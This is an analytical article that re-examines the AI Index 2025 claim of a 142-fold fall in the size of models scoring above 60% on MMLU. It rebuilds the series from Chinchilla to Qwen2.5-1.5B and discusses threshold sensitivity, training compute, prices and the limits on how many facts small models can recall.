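# The AI Index 2025 claim that models scoring above 60% on MMLU shrank 142-fold

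## What the AI Index reported and what it measured

The AI Index is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). One of the headline figures in the 2025 edition, published on 7 April 2025, concerns the size of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The figure uses scores from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam. According to chapter 2 of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the smallest model that scored above 60% in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed 60% with 3.8 billion parameters. Stanford HAI describes the change as "a 142-fold reduction in over two years".

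The arithmetic is a single division: 540 / 3.8 = 142.1. As a percentage, the fall is 99.3%.

The claim is the eighth of ten highlights at the start of the chapter. It appears again in the body text, beside a chart of the smallest models scoring above 60% on MMLU from 2022 to 2024. The chart has five points on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Times smaller than the model above |
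|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | 540 | – |
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | 65 | 8.3 |
| Llama 2 34B | Meta | 34 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 7 | 4.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | Microsoft | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The four steps multiply to 142. The first is the largest, and it depends on PaLM being the right place to start, which is doubtful. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), published the month before PaLM, had already reported a score of 67.6% on MMLU for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Stanford HAI credits the chart's data to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) from Microsoft, which developed the last model in the series.

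### Parameters, tokens and tuning

A language model is in effect a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The parameters are the numbers in the formula that developers adjust automatically until its predictions fit the training text. A model's size is its number of parameters. Developers measure training data in tokens. Phi-3-mini has a vocabulary of about 32,000 different tokens.

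PaLM and Phi-3-mini are both dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, so their parameter counts are a clear measure of size. Microsoft's later Phi-3.5-MoE has 42 billion parameters but uses only 6.6 billion of them on any one token, and a chart like Stanford HAI's could give either number as its size.

A base model has had only its main training on text. It continues whatever text a user gives it, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers usually train it further on examples of requests and good replies to produce an instruction-tuned model. PaLM is a base model, while the Phi-3-mini that Microsoft tested had already been tuned for chat.

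### The exam

By 2020, language models had twice caught up with people on a general language test within about a year of its release. In response, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of subjects that people have to study. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and professional law. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Using public questions is one reason to worry about contamination (test questions turning up in a model's training data).

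The questions vary widely in difficulty. One high-school mathematics question involves counting the whole numbers from 25 to 100, and the options include both 75 and the correct 76. A professional medicine question describes a 33-year-old man whose thyroid was removed because of cancer. The surgeon tied off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck, and his blood calcium is now too low. To identify the damaged vessel, a candidate has to recognize that low calcium points to the parathyroid glands and know that they get their blood from a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery at the base of the neck.

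Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Non-specialists recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without testing a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile score of human test-takers where exam results were available (around 87% for medical licensing) and made an educated guess for the other subjects. Stanford HAI plots the 89.8% estimate as the "human baseline". A model that knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 60%.

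The exam is usually run 5-shot. Before each new question, the tester places five solved questions from the same subject, always the same five, and ends the text with the word "Answer:". The model gives a probability for each of the letters A to D as the next token, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. It doesn't write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 37.7% without the solved examples and 43.9% with them.

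Scores in the paper that introduced MMLU did not depend on size alone. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, the largest with 13 billion parameters, scored between 25% and 26%, which is chance. But Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model whose developers had tuned it on other question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%, beating the full GPT-3, which is 16 times its size.

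### Where the best models stand now

The best models' MMLU scores now cover most of the range between 60% and 100%. The highest score in the 2025 Index was 92.3%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, which is above the estimate for experts. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, now routinely exceed 90%, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Some developers have stopped publishing a score. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are among the models with no reported MMLU result in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though a developer may also leave out a test because of cost or marketing.

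This condition is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point where the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are also near the highest score on record. Akhtar and colleagues found it in nearly half of the 60 tests they studied. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the error expected from a limited number of questions. The textbook error for a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). By default, they replace n with its square root, which makes the error larger, so that very long tests do not dominate the results. Two models near 92% on MMLU's 14,079 questions must differ by about 0.6 points to count as different at the usual 95% level under the textbook formula. Under the stricter formula they must differ by about 7 points, and a model at 92% has only 8 points left to gain.

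Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has a chart for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo score about one point apart on MMLU but nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Even on MMLU-Pro, the 15 best models now score between 87% and 91%.

MMLU's saturation doesn't invalidate the comparison between PaLM and Phi-3-mini. Saturation affects scores near the top of the scale, and a model in the fifties or sixties still has plenty of room to score higher or lower. The 60% threshold was close to the best score any model had achieved in 2022, and is now about 30 points below the best.

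### The two end points

Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced Google's PaLM model on 4 April 2022 in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. Google had trained it on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, then the largest TPU configuration it had used for training. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists PaLM's 5-shot MMLU score as 69.3%, with 81.0% in the social sciences and 55.6% in science and mathematics. In the same table, a smaller PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored 53.7%, and one with 8 billion scored 25.4%, no better than guessing.

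Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in April 2024 and reported a 5-shot MMLU score of 68.8%. It has less than half the parameters of the PaLM model that scored at chance. That contrast is in some ways more striking than the 142-fold ratio, because the two models are broadly similar in scale and only two years apart.

PaLM and Phi-3-mini are half a point apart. By the textbook formula, two equally able models at this level could differ by about 1.1 points just because of which questions were asked, so the scores are effectively level. A 60% threshold alone would also have allowed a comparison between a large model at 80% and a small one at 61%, in which case much of the apparent shrinkage would have been a drop in performance. The 142-fold ratio holds at nearly equal scores, which is a stronger result than Stanford HAI's wording conveys.

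Tuning is one reason the MMLU scores of Phi-3-mini and PaLM are less comparable than they look. Touvron and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B a brief round of instruction tuning, and its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. In the same comparison, tuned versions of two 62-billion-parameter PaLM models scored 3.3 and 4.5 points higher than the untuned ones. If tuning raised Phi-3-mini's score by similar amounts, its base model would have scored between 63% and 66%, still above the 60% threshold but below PaLM.

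Scores can also depend on who did the testing. Stanford HAI takes companies' reported scores as accurate, but warns that developers' MMLU scores can differ from those of academic researchers by as much as five points. There is some evidence that Microsoft did not inflate Phi-3-mini's score. It tested the model and its rivals with the same internal set-up, and did not adopt a small formatting change (two hash marks before each question) that it knew would improve the model's results on many tests. Subtracting either five points for the tester or five and a half for tuning leaves Phi-3-mini above 60%. Subtracting both would leave it at about 58%, but that is a worst case and there is no particular reason to expect it.

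### Why the figure mattered, and how it travelled

Stanford HAI presents the rise of small models as a sign of algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers can achieve more with less data and at lower training cost. However, Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, more than twice the 1.4 trillion that Meta used for LLaMA-65B, so the claim about data needs qualification. Stanford HAI also says that efficiency gains and growing datasets could together produce still stronger models.

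Smaller models are typically faster and cheaper to run, so developers and businesses with modest means can afford to build on them. Microsoft compressed Phi-3-mini to four bits per parameter, which reduced it to about 1.8 gigabytes, and ran it on an iPhone 14 without an internet connection at more than 12 tokens a second. At the same compression, PaLM's parameters would fill about 270 gigabytes. Stanford HAI calls 2024 a breakthrough year for small models and mentions several others, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

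The 142-fold figure is the first of the ten takeaways in *AI Index 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI's short summary for the public. Nicola Jones reported it the same day in a news article for *Nature*, which also ran in Scientific American as *Where AI Is Now* (2025). Jones gave both parameter counts correctly and wrote that the 2024 model had achieved "the same score". This is a stronger claim than the Index's "same threshold", but the two scores were nearly equal.

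Elsewhere in the article, Jones made the broader claim that a modern model can, "thanks to better algorithms", match the performance of one 100 times larger from two years earlier. This extends a result on one exam to performance in general and attributes the fall in size to algorithms alone. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University whom Jones interviewed, was less definite about the cause. He said that some small models can emulate the behaviour of larger ones, and that others benefit from better hardware as well as better algorithms. Jones then linked these advances to a separate figure in the Index, which showed that the price of using a model that scores just over 60% on MMLU fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens. The 7-cent price is for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which is not in the chart of shrinking models.

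## Rebuilding the list of smallest models

Most developers publish both a model's parameter count and its MMLU score, so anyone can rebuild the series behind the 142-fold figure. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the threshold at a 5-shot MMLU score above 60.0%.
2. Take the dense models whose developers have published their size. This rules out OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which scored about 70% but whose size OpenAI kept to itself.
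3. Use the developer's own score where there is one, and the base model's score where there is a choice.
4. Sort the models by publication date, and keep each one only if it is smaller than every earlier model that passed.

Some of the scores in the table come from sources cited above. The others come from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), *Yi* (2024) by the Chinese company 01.AI, and the Qwen2.5 announcement by Alibaba's Qwen team.

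| Model | Published | Parameters (billions) | MMLU (%) | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 | 67.6 | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* |
| PaLM-cont | late 2022 | 62 | 62.8 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 34B | July 2023 | 34 | 62.6 | *Llama 2* |
| InternLM-20B | September 2023 | 20 | 62.1 | *Yi* |
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 14 | 66.7 | *Yi* |
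| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 | 60.1 | *Mistral 7B* |
| Yi-6B | March 2024 | 6 | 63.2 | *Yi* |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 | 68.8 | *Phi-3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 1.54 | 60.9 | Qwen |

PaLM and LLaMA-65B are in Stanford HAI's chart but not in this table, because a smaller model had scored above 60% before each of them. Six of the table's nine models are missing from the chart. Of those six, only Chinchilla and Qwen2.5-1.5B change the ratio, and the other four are intermediate steps.

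### The first model

DeepMind, a sister company of Google, published Chinchilla's results in late March 2022, less than a week before Google announced PaLM. Chinchilla came within two points of PaLM's score with about an eighth of the parameters. DeepMind built it to test a suspicion that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computing. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

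In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast 15 months early.

Stanford HAI knew of Chinchilla, since the page after the chart lists it with PaLM as one of Google's 2022 models. Starting the series from Chinchilla gives a ratio of 70 / 3.8, or about 18. The comparison is also fair because the two models perform similarly, with Phi-3-mini scoring 1.2 points higher.

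Other reasonable starting points give similar ratios. Stanford HAI refers to the smallest model "in 2022", and by the end of that year Google had a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, trained for longer than the original, that scored 62.8%. Starting from that model (PaLM-cont in the table) gives a ratio of 16. If only models that outside researchers could download are counted, the starting point is LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, and the ratio is 17.

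DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021 and reported its MMLU score as 60.0%, so the unrounded score may have been slightly above or below 60%. If it was above, a series starting in 2021 would begin at 280 billion parameters and shrink 74-fold by Phi-3-mini. PaLM would still not belong in the series, because Gopher was both earlier and smaller.

### The last model

Stanford HAI's chart stops at Phi-3-mini in April 2024, although the benchmark scores in that part of the Index were current to mid-February 2025. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion base model scored 60.9% on MMLU. Its exact size is 1.54 billion parameters, 351 times smaller than PaLM and 45 times smaller than Chinchilla. Stanford HAI included Qwen2.5 in its timeline of notable 2024 releases and remarked on its efficient smaller models.

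The first model in the comparison makes the 142-fold figure too high, and the last makes it too low. Correcting both gives a 45-fold reduction, about a third of the published figure.

I would not treat the 45-fold and 18-fold reductions as equivalent, because Qwen2.5-1.5B scored almost seven points below Chinchilla. Some of the extra reduction in size comes from accepting a lower score. The next model up, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 65.6% with 3.09 billion parameters. It is 23 times smaller than Chinchilla and scored only two points lower.

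The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.49 billion parameters, scored 47.5% on MMLU, well short of 60%. Later releases can only lower the minimum size, so the smallest qualifying model in late 2026 has at most 1.54 billion parameters. A model under 1 billion that passed 60% would be more than 70 times smaller than Chinchilla and more than 540 times smaller than PaLM.

The record has also become harder to follow. In its 2024 announcement, Qwen gave ordinary MMLU scores only for base models and used revised versions of the test for the instruction-tuned ones. Stanford HAI's 2025 chapter had a section called "Improved Performance From Smaller Models", but the contents list for the same chapter in the 2026 edition has no such heading.

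### How fast the record fell

We can compare series of different lengths by their halving times. If size falls by a factor R over t months, the halving time is t / log₂ R. From PaLM to Phi-3-mini, R is 142 and log₂ R is 7.15, so size halved about seven times in just under 25 months.

| From | To | Ratio | Months | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Phi-3-mini | 142 | 24.6 | 3.4 |
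| Chinchilla | Phi-3-mini | 18 | 24.8 | 5.9 |
| PaLM | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 351 | 29.5 | 3.5 |
| Chinchilla | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 | 29.7 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | Phi-3-mini | 17 | 13.8 | 3.4 |

Replacing PaLM with Chinchilla lengthens the halving time from about three and a half months to between five and six. But the last row, which starts in 2023, gives 3.4 months again, because the decline was very uneven. The record took almost 16 months to halve from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters to Llama 2's 34 billion. It then fell ninefold in the nine months to Phi-3-mini, halving about every three months. An average over the whole period describes neither stretch well and would be a poor basis for a forecast.

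### How much depends on the threshold

With a 60% threshold, a tenth of a point can decide whether a model qualifies. For a score near 60% on MMLU's 14,079 questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 14,079), or about 0.4 points. Mistral 7B's official score of 60.1% is 0.1 points above the threshold, a quarter of the standard error, so it would have little better than an even chance of passing again on a fresh set of similar questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 60.9%, is about two standard errors above the threshold.

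Differences between testers are larger. Microsoft measured Mistral 7B at 61.7% in one table of the *Phi-3 Technical Report* and listed it at 60.3% in a later one. Qwen lists 64.2% for Mistral-7B without giving a version number, so this score may be for a later release. Touvron and colleagues also give two scores for one model, listing the original 62-billion-parameter PaLM at 53.7% in one table and 55.1% in the next.

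01.AI investigated why its results for other companies' models differed from the published ones, and attributed most of the gap to differences in how testers worded prompts, processed answers and sampled the models' output. Scores for its own Yi-6B show how easily such choices can move a model across the 60% threshold. The base model scored 63.2%, while the chat version scored 61.0% with five solved examples in the prompt and 58.2% with none. When 01.AI compressed the chat model to four bits per parameter, its score with five examples fell to 59.9%, a loss the company reasonably describes as close to nothing.

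Companies also differ in how they report their rivals' scores. For two competing model families, Meta reported the better of its own measurement and the published score. 01.AI used published scores when they were available and otherwise ran its own tests.

The Llama 2 models give a rough idea of how MMLU scores rise with model size. Meta trained them in the same way at several sizes, and *Llama 2* lists scores of 54.8% at 13 billion parameters and 68.9% at 70 billion. That is about 5.8 points for each doubling, so one point corresponds to a difference in size of roughly 13%. Even a five-point disagreement between testers would correspond to a factor of only 1.8 in size, compared with a factor of 7.7 from choosing PaLM over Chinchilla.

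### Faulty questions

Some of MMLU's questions have no right answer, or the wrong one marked as right. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether that option matched the official answer. After allowing for the different sizes of the subjects, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, which would be about 900 questions in the test set.

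Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. The official answer to one question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry, some multi-line questions were split incorrectly, so part of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in the test.

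These errors lower most scores a little. Suppose a model gets 60% of the sound questions right and does no better than chance on the faulty ones. Its overall score will be 0.935 × 60 + 0.065 × 25, or 57.7%. If that were the threshold on the published test, LLaMA-33B would just pass, with 57.8%. It would enter the list in February 2023, and Llama 2 34B, which is slightly larger, would be left off. The assumption about guessing is only approximate, since Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

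### The series at 65%

Raising the threshold to 65% removes all three models in the middle of Stanford HAI's chart, because LLaMA-65B, Llama 2 34B and Mistral 7B all scored between 60% and 64%. The table compares the record-holders at the two thresholds, with sizes in billions of parameters. Flan-PaLM-cont, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM-cont, scored 66.1%.

| Date | Smallest above 60% | Smallest above 65% |
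|---|---|---|
| End of March 2022 | Chinchilla (70) | Chinchilla (70) |
| End of 2022 | PaLM-cont (62) | Flan-PaLM-cont (62) |
| End of July 2023 | Llama 2 34B (34) | Flan-PaLM-cont (62) |
| End of October 2023 | Mistral 7B (7) | Qwen-14B (14) |
| End of April 2024 | Phi-3-mini (3.8) | Phi-3-mini (3.8) |
| End of September 2024 | Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.54) | Qwen2.5-3B (3.09) |

The 18-fold ratio between Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini is the same at the 60% and 65% thresholds, because both models scored above 67%. The 45-fold ratio falls to 23-fold at 65%, and the halving time from Chinchilla to September 2024 rises from 5.4 months to 6.6.

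## Converting a fall in size into a gain in efficiency

A model with fewer parameters takes up less memory and does less arithmetic for each token it produces. Both fall in direct proportion to size. Training is different, because its cost also depends on how much text the developer uses. For dense models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* uses a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

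Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The parameters of a finished model are no longer adjusted, so generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter.

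### Compute and memory

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM's training data as 780 billion tokens and its training compute as 2.53 × 10²⁴ operations, which agrees with the formula. The table compares PaLM with Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini.

| | PaLM | Chinchilla | Phi-3-mini | Change from PaLM | Change from Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 540 | 70 | 3.8 | ÷ 142 | ÷ 18 |
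| Training tokens (billions) | 780 | 1,400 | 3,300 | × 4.2 | × 2.4 |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.4 | 20 | 870 | × 600 | × 43 |
| Training compute (10²² operations) | 253 | 59 | 7.5 | ÷ 34 | ÷ 7.8 |
| Memory at 16 bits per parameter (GB) | 1,080 | 140 | 7.6 | ÷ 142 | ÷ 18 |
| Operations per generated token (billions) | 1,080 | 140 | 7.6 | ÷ 142 | ÷ 18 |

Phi-3-mini used about a thirty-fourth of PaLM's training compute and an eighth of Chinchilla's. These are large reductions at nearly equal MMLU scores, but much smaller than the reductions in size. Stanford HAI estimates that PaLM cost about $12 million to train at cloud rental prices. At the same price per operation, Phi-3-mini's training run would have cost about $360,000.

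The memory figures cover only the parameters. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and longer texts need more. The four-bit version of Phi-3-mini that Microsoft ran on a phone needs 1.8 gigabytes instead of 7.6.

Most of the fall in size came from training smaller models on more tokens per parameter. Training compute is C = 6rN², where N is the number of parameters and r is the number of training tokens per parameter, so N = √(C / 6r). A model can therefore shrink because its developer uses less compute or trains it on more tokens per parameter. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, lower compute accounts for a factor of √7.8, or 2.8, and more tokens per parameter for a factor of √43, or 6.6, which together give the 18-fold fall. From PaLM to Phi-3-mini, the two factors are 5.8 and 24.5.

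DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and text. Earlier researchers had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. DeepMind concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's training compute would have been enough for a model of about 145 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini's for one of about 25 billion. Microsoft made Phi-3-mini more than six times smaller. By DeepMind's rule, this uses training compute inefficiently, but it reduces the compute needed each time the model is used.

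### How Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini

Microsoft credits Phi-3-mini's performance to its training data. The model's structure is similar to Llama 2's, and it splits text into tokens in nearly the same way. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the main training had two phases. The first taught general knowledge and language, using mostly web pages that Microsoft had filtered by "educational level". The second combined a more strictly filtered selection of those pages with text written by other language models, to teach logical reasoning and specialised skills.

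Microsoft deliberately filtered out some facts. Its example is the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, which might be useful training material for a very large model. Microsoft preferred to save a small model's capacity for reasoning.

After the main training, Microsoft tuned the model, also in two stages. It first trained the model on selected examples of good responses in areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and safety. It then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

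A larger model in the same family supports Microsoft's explanation. Phi-3-medium has 14 billion parameters and the same architecture as Phi-3-mini, and was trained on the same data for slightly more passes. It scored 78.0% on MMLU, against 54.8% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The comparison is not controlled, because Phi-3-medium had been tuned and different companies tested the two models. However, differences in tuning and testing typically move scores by about five points each, which is too little to explain a 23-point gap.

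The compute figures for Phi-3-mini omit the larger models that filtered its web pages and wrote some of its text. Microsoft does not report how much compute they used, but it could easily have been substantial. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. It would use as much compute as Phi-3-mini's whole training run after about 380 billion tokens, or 11% of the number used to train Phi-3-mini. Training the larger models also took compute, although that is spread over many other uses. The 34-fold and 8-fold savings therefore apply to the final training run and overstate the saving for the whole project.

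### Prices

Stanford HAI also reports that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8% fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to 7 cents for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B in October 2024. This result is separate from the 142-fold fall in size and covers different models. Each price is an average that weights input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens.

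Stanford HAI describes the period as about 18 months, but the two dates are 23 months apart. Over 23 months, the price fell about 19-fold a year, whereas 18 months would imply 43-fold. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the price of scoring above 50% fell from $15 to $0.12 in seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

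Besides model size, prices reflect hardware costs, which fall by about 30% a year according to Stanford HAI, improvements in the software that runs models, and changes in companies' profit margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, quotes an estimate from a 2025 paper, *Price of Progress*, that tries to separate these effects. *Price of Progress* looked only at open models, to limit the influence of competition, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. That left an efficiency gain of around threefold a year, far below the 19-fold fall in the headline price.

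### The densing law

The best-known attempt to turn shrinking models into a general trend is by Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 68.9% on MMLU, almost the same as Phi-3-mini. With the Llama 2 family as the reference, Phi-3-mini has a density of 70 / 3.8, or about 18.

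Xiao and colleagues built their own reference by training small models of 5 million to 830 million parameters and fitting a curve for how prediction error on test answers falls with model size and training data. Models this small mostly score at chance, so they used larger models to help fit a second curve that converts prediction error into test scores. Running both curves backwards from a score gives the effective size, which is the number of parameters the reference model would need to reach that score, assuming it was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

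They applied the method to 29 open base models, using MMLU and four tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at any time, ρ, followed the line ln ρ = At + B, with t in days and A about 0.007, so density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that this version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

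These figures are close to the 3.4-month halving time for record-holding sizes from LLaMA-65B to Phi-3-mini, as expected, since both series begin with LLaMA. Starting earlier gives a slower rate. When Xiao and colleagues used MMLU alone and included models going back to GPT-3, density doubled about every 4.7 months before ChatGPT's release and about every three months afterwards. They note that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models, and that some developers optimise for well-known tests. The team also develops MiniCPM, one of the densest models in the study.

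A denser model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data, and training on more data takes more compute. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, the 8-billion-parameter version needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 22% more than Chinchilla, a model almost nine times as large. Microsoft measured the tuned version at 66.5% on MMLU, about a point below Chinchilla. But the smaller model uses about 124 billion fewer operations for each token it generates, so it would make up the difference in training compute after roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, which a popular model could plausibly reach.

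### Progress measured in compute

Many researchers measure efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the required compute fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, training compute halved every 8.4 months, nearly matching that estimate. From PaLM to Phi-3-mini, it halved every 4.9 months.

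In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. They also overlapped, so the measured total gain was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

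Larger gains came from two changes whose value grows with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind modern language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch improved efficiency 352-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The other was DeepMind's new balance between model size and training data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. With smaller changes included, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The estimate extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends.

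The 3.7-fold figure helps explain the largest step in Stanford HAI's chart. Chinchilla came within two points of PaLM using 4.3 times less compute, and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of that saving. Chinchilla came out before PaLM, so counting the saving as progress made after PaLM makes later progress look about twice as fast. Gundlach and colleagues describe a more extreme example, in which one series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

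Other recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an annual gain of 16-fold to 60-fold, using models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend through the most compute-efficient models at each date and includes gains from tuning, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out.

| Estimate | Period | What fell | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
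| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute | 2.1-fold |
| Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini | 2022–2024 | Training compute | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Training compute | 2.8-fold |
| PaLM to Phi-3-mini | 2022–2024 | Training compute | 5.6-fold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Training compute | 16- to 60-fold |
| Tsinghua University | 2023–2025 | Parameters | 11-fold |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Parameters | 12-fold |
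| Stanford HAI | 2022–2024 | Price | 19-fold |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. Phi-3-mini fits this explanation well. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their lower estimate may miss much of the improvement due to better data.

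### Equal scores, unequal knowledge

Phi-3-mini's MMLU score is close to those of much larger models, but its scores on other tests can be very different from theirs. The table gives Microsoft's own measurements. Mixtral, a Mistral AI model, has 45 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. GSM-8K contains school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions with no answer options.

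| Test (%) | Phi-3-mini | Mistral 7B | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| GSM-8K | 82.5 | 46.4 | 64.7 | 78.1 |
| TriviaQA | 64.0 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 85.8 |

Phi-3-mini is within three points of Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on MMLU and beats both at mathematics. But on TriviaQA, a test of trivia, it is 18 points behind Mixtral and 22 behind GPT-3.5. Even Mistral 7B, which has a much lower MMLU score, beats it by 11 points. Size is only part of the reason. Phi-3-small, with 7 billion parameters, scored 75.7% on MMLU but 58.1% on TriviaQA, lower than Phi-3-mini, so Microsoft's choice of training data probably matters too.

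Language is another weakness. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Phi-3-mini averaged 47.3%, more than 20 points below its score in English.

There is a theoretical reason to expect small models to know fewer facts. The year an obscure museum opened can't be worked out like the answer to a sum, so a model has to store it. Experiments suggest that models can hold only about two to four bits of factual information per parameter. At that rate, Phi-3-mini could store at most one or two gigabytes of facts, and Chinchilla 18 times as much.

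*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether this limit still applies to newer models. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, many about founding dates or little-known computer scientists, and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. Across 93 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. On that trend, a model 18 times smaller than another would score about 20 points lower.

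Li then used 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to estimate how release date affects factual recall at a fixed size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a fixed size would rise every 3.5 months by as much as they do when model size doubles, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a separate comparison of 30 models, MMLU scores at a fixed size rose by 0.58 points a month. Newer small models have improved on MMLU without a matching improvement in their recall of obscure facts.

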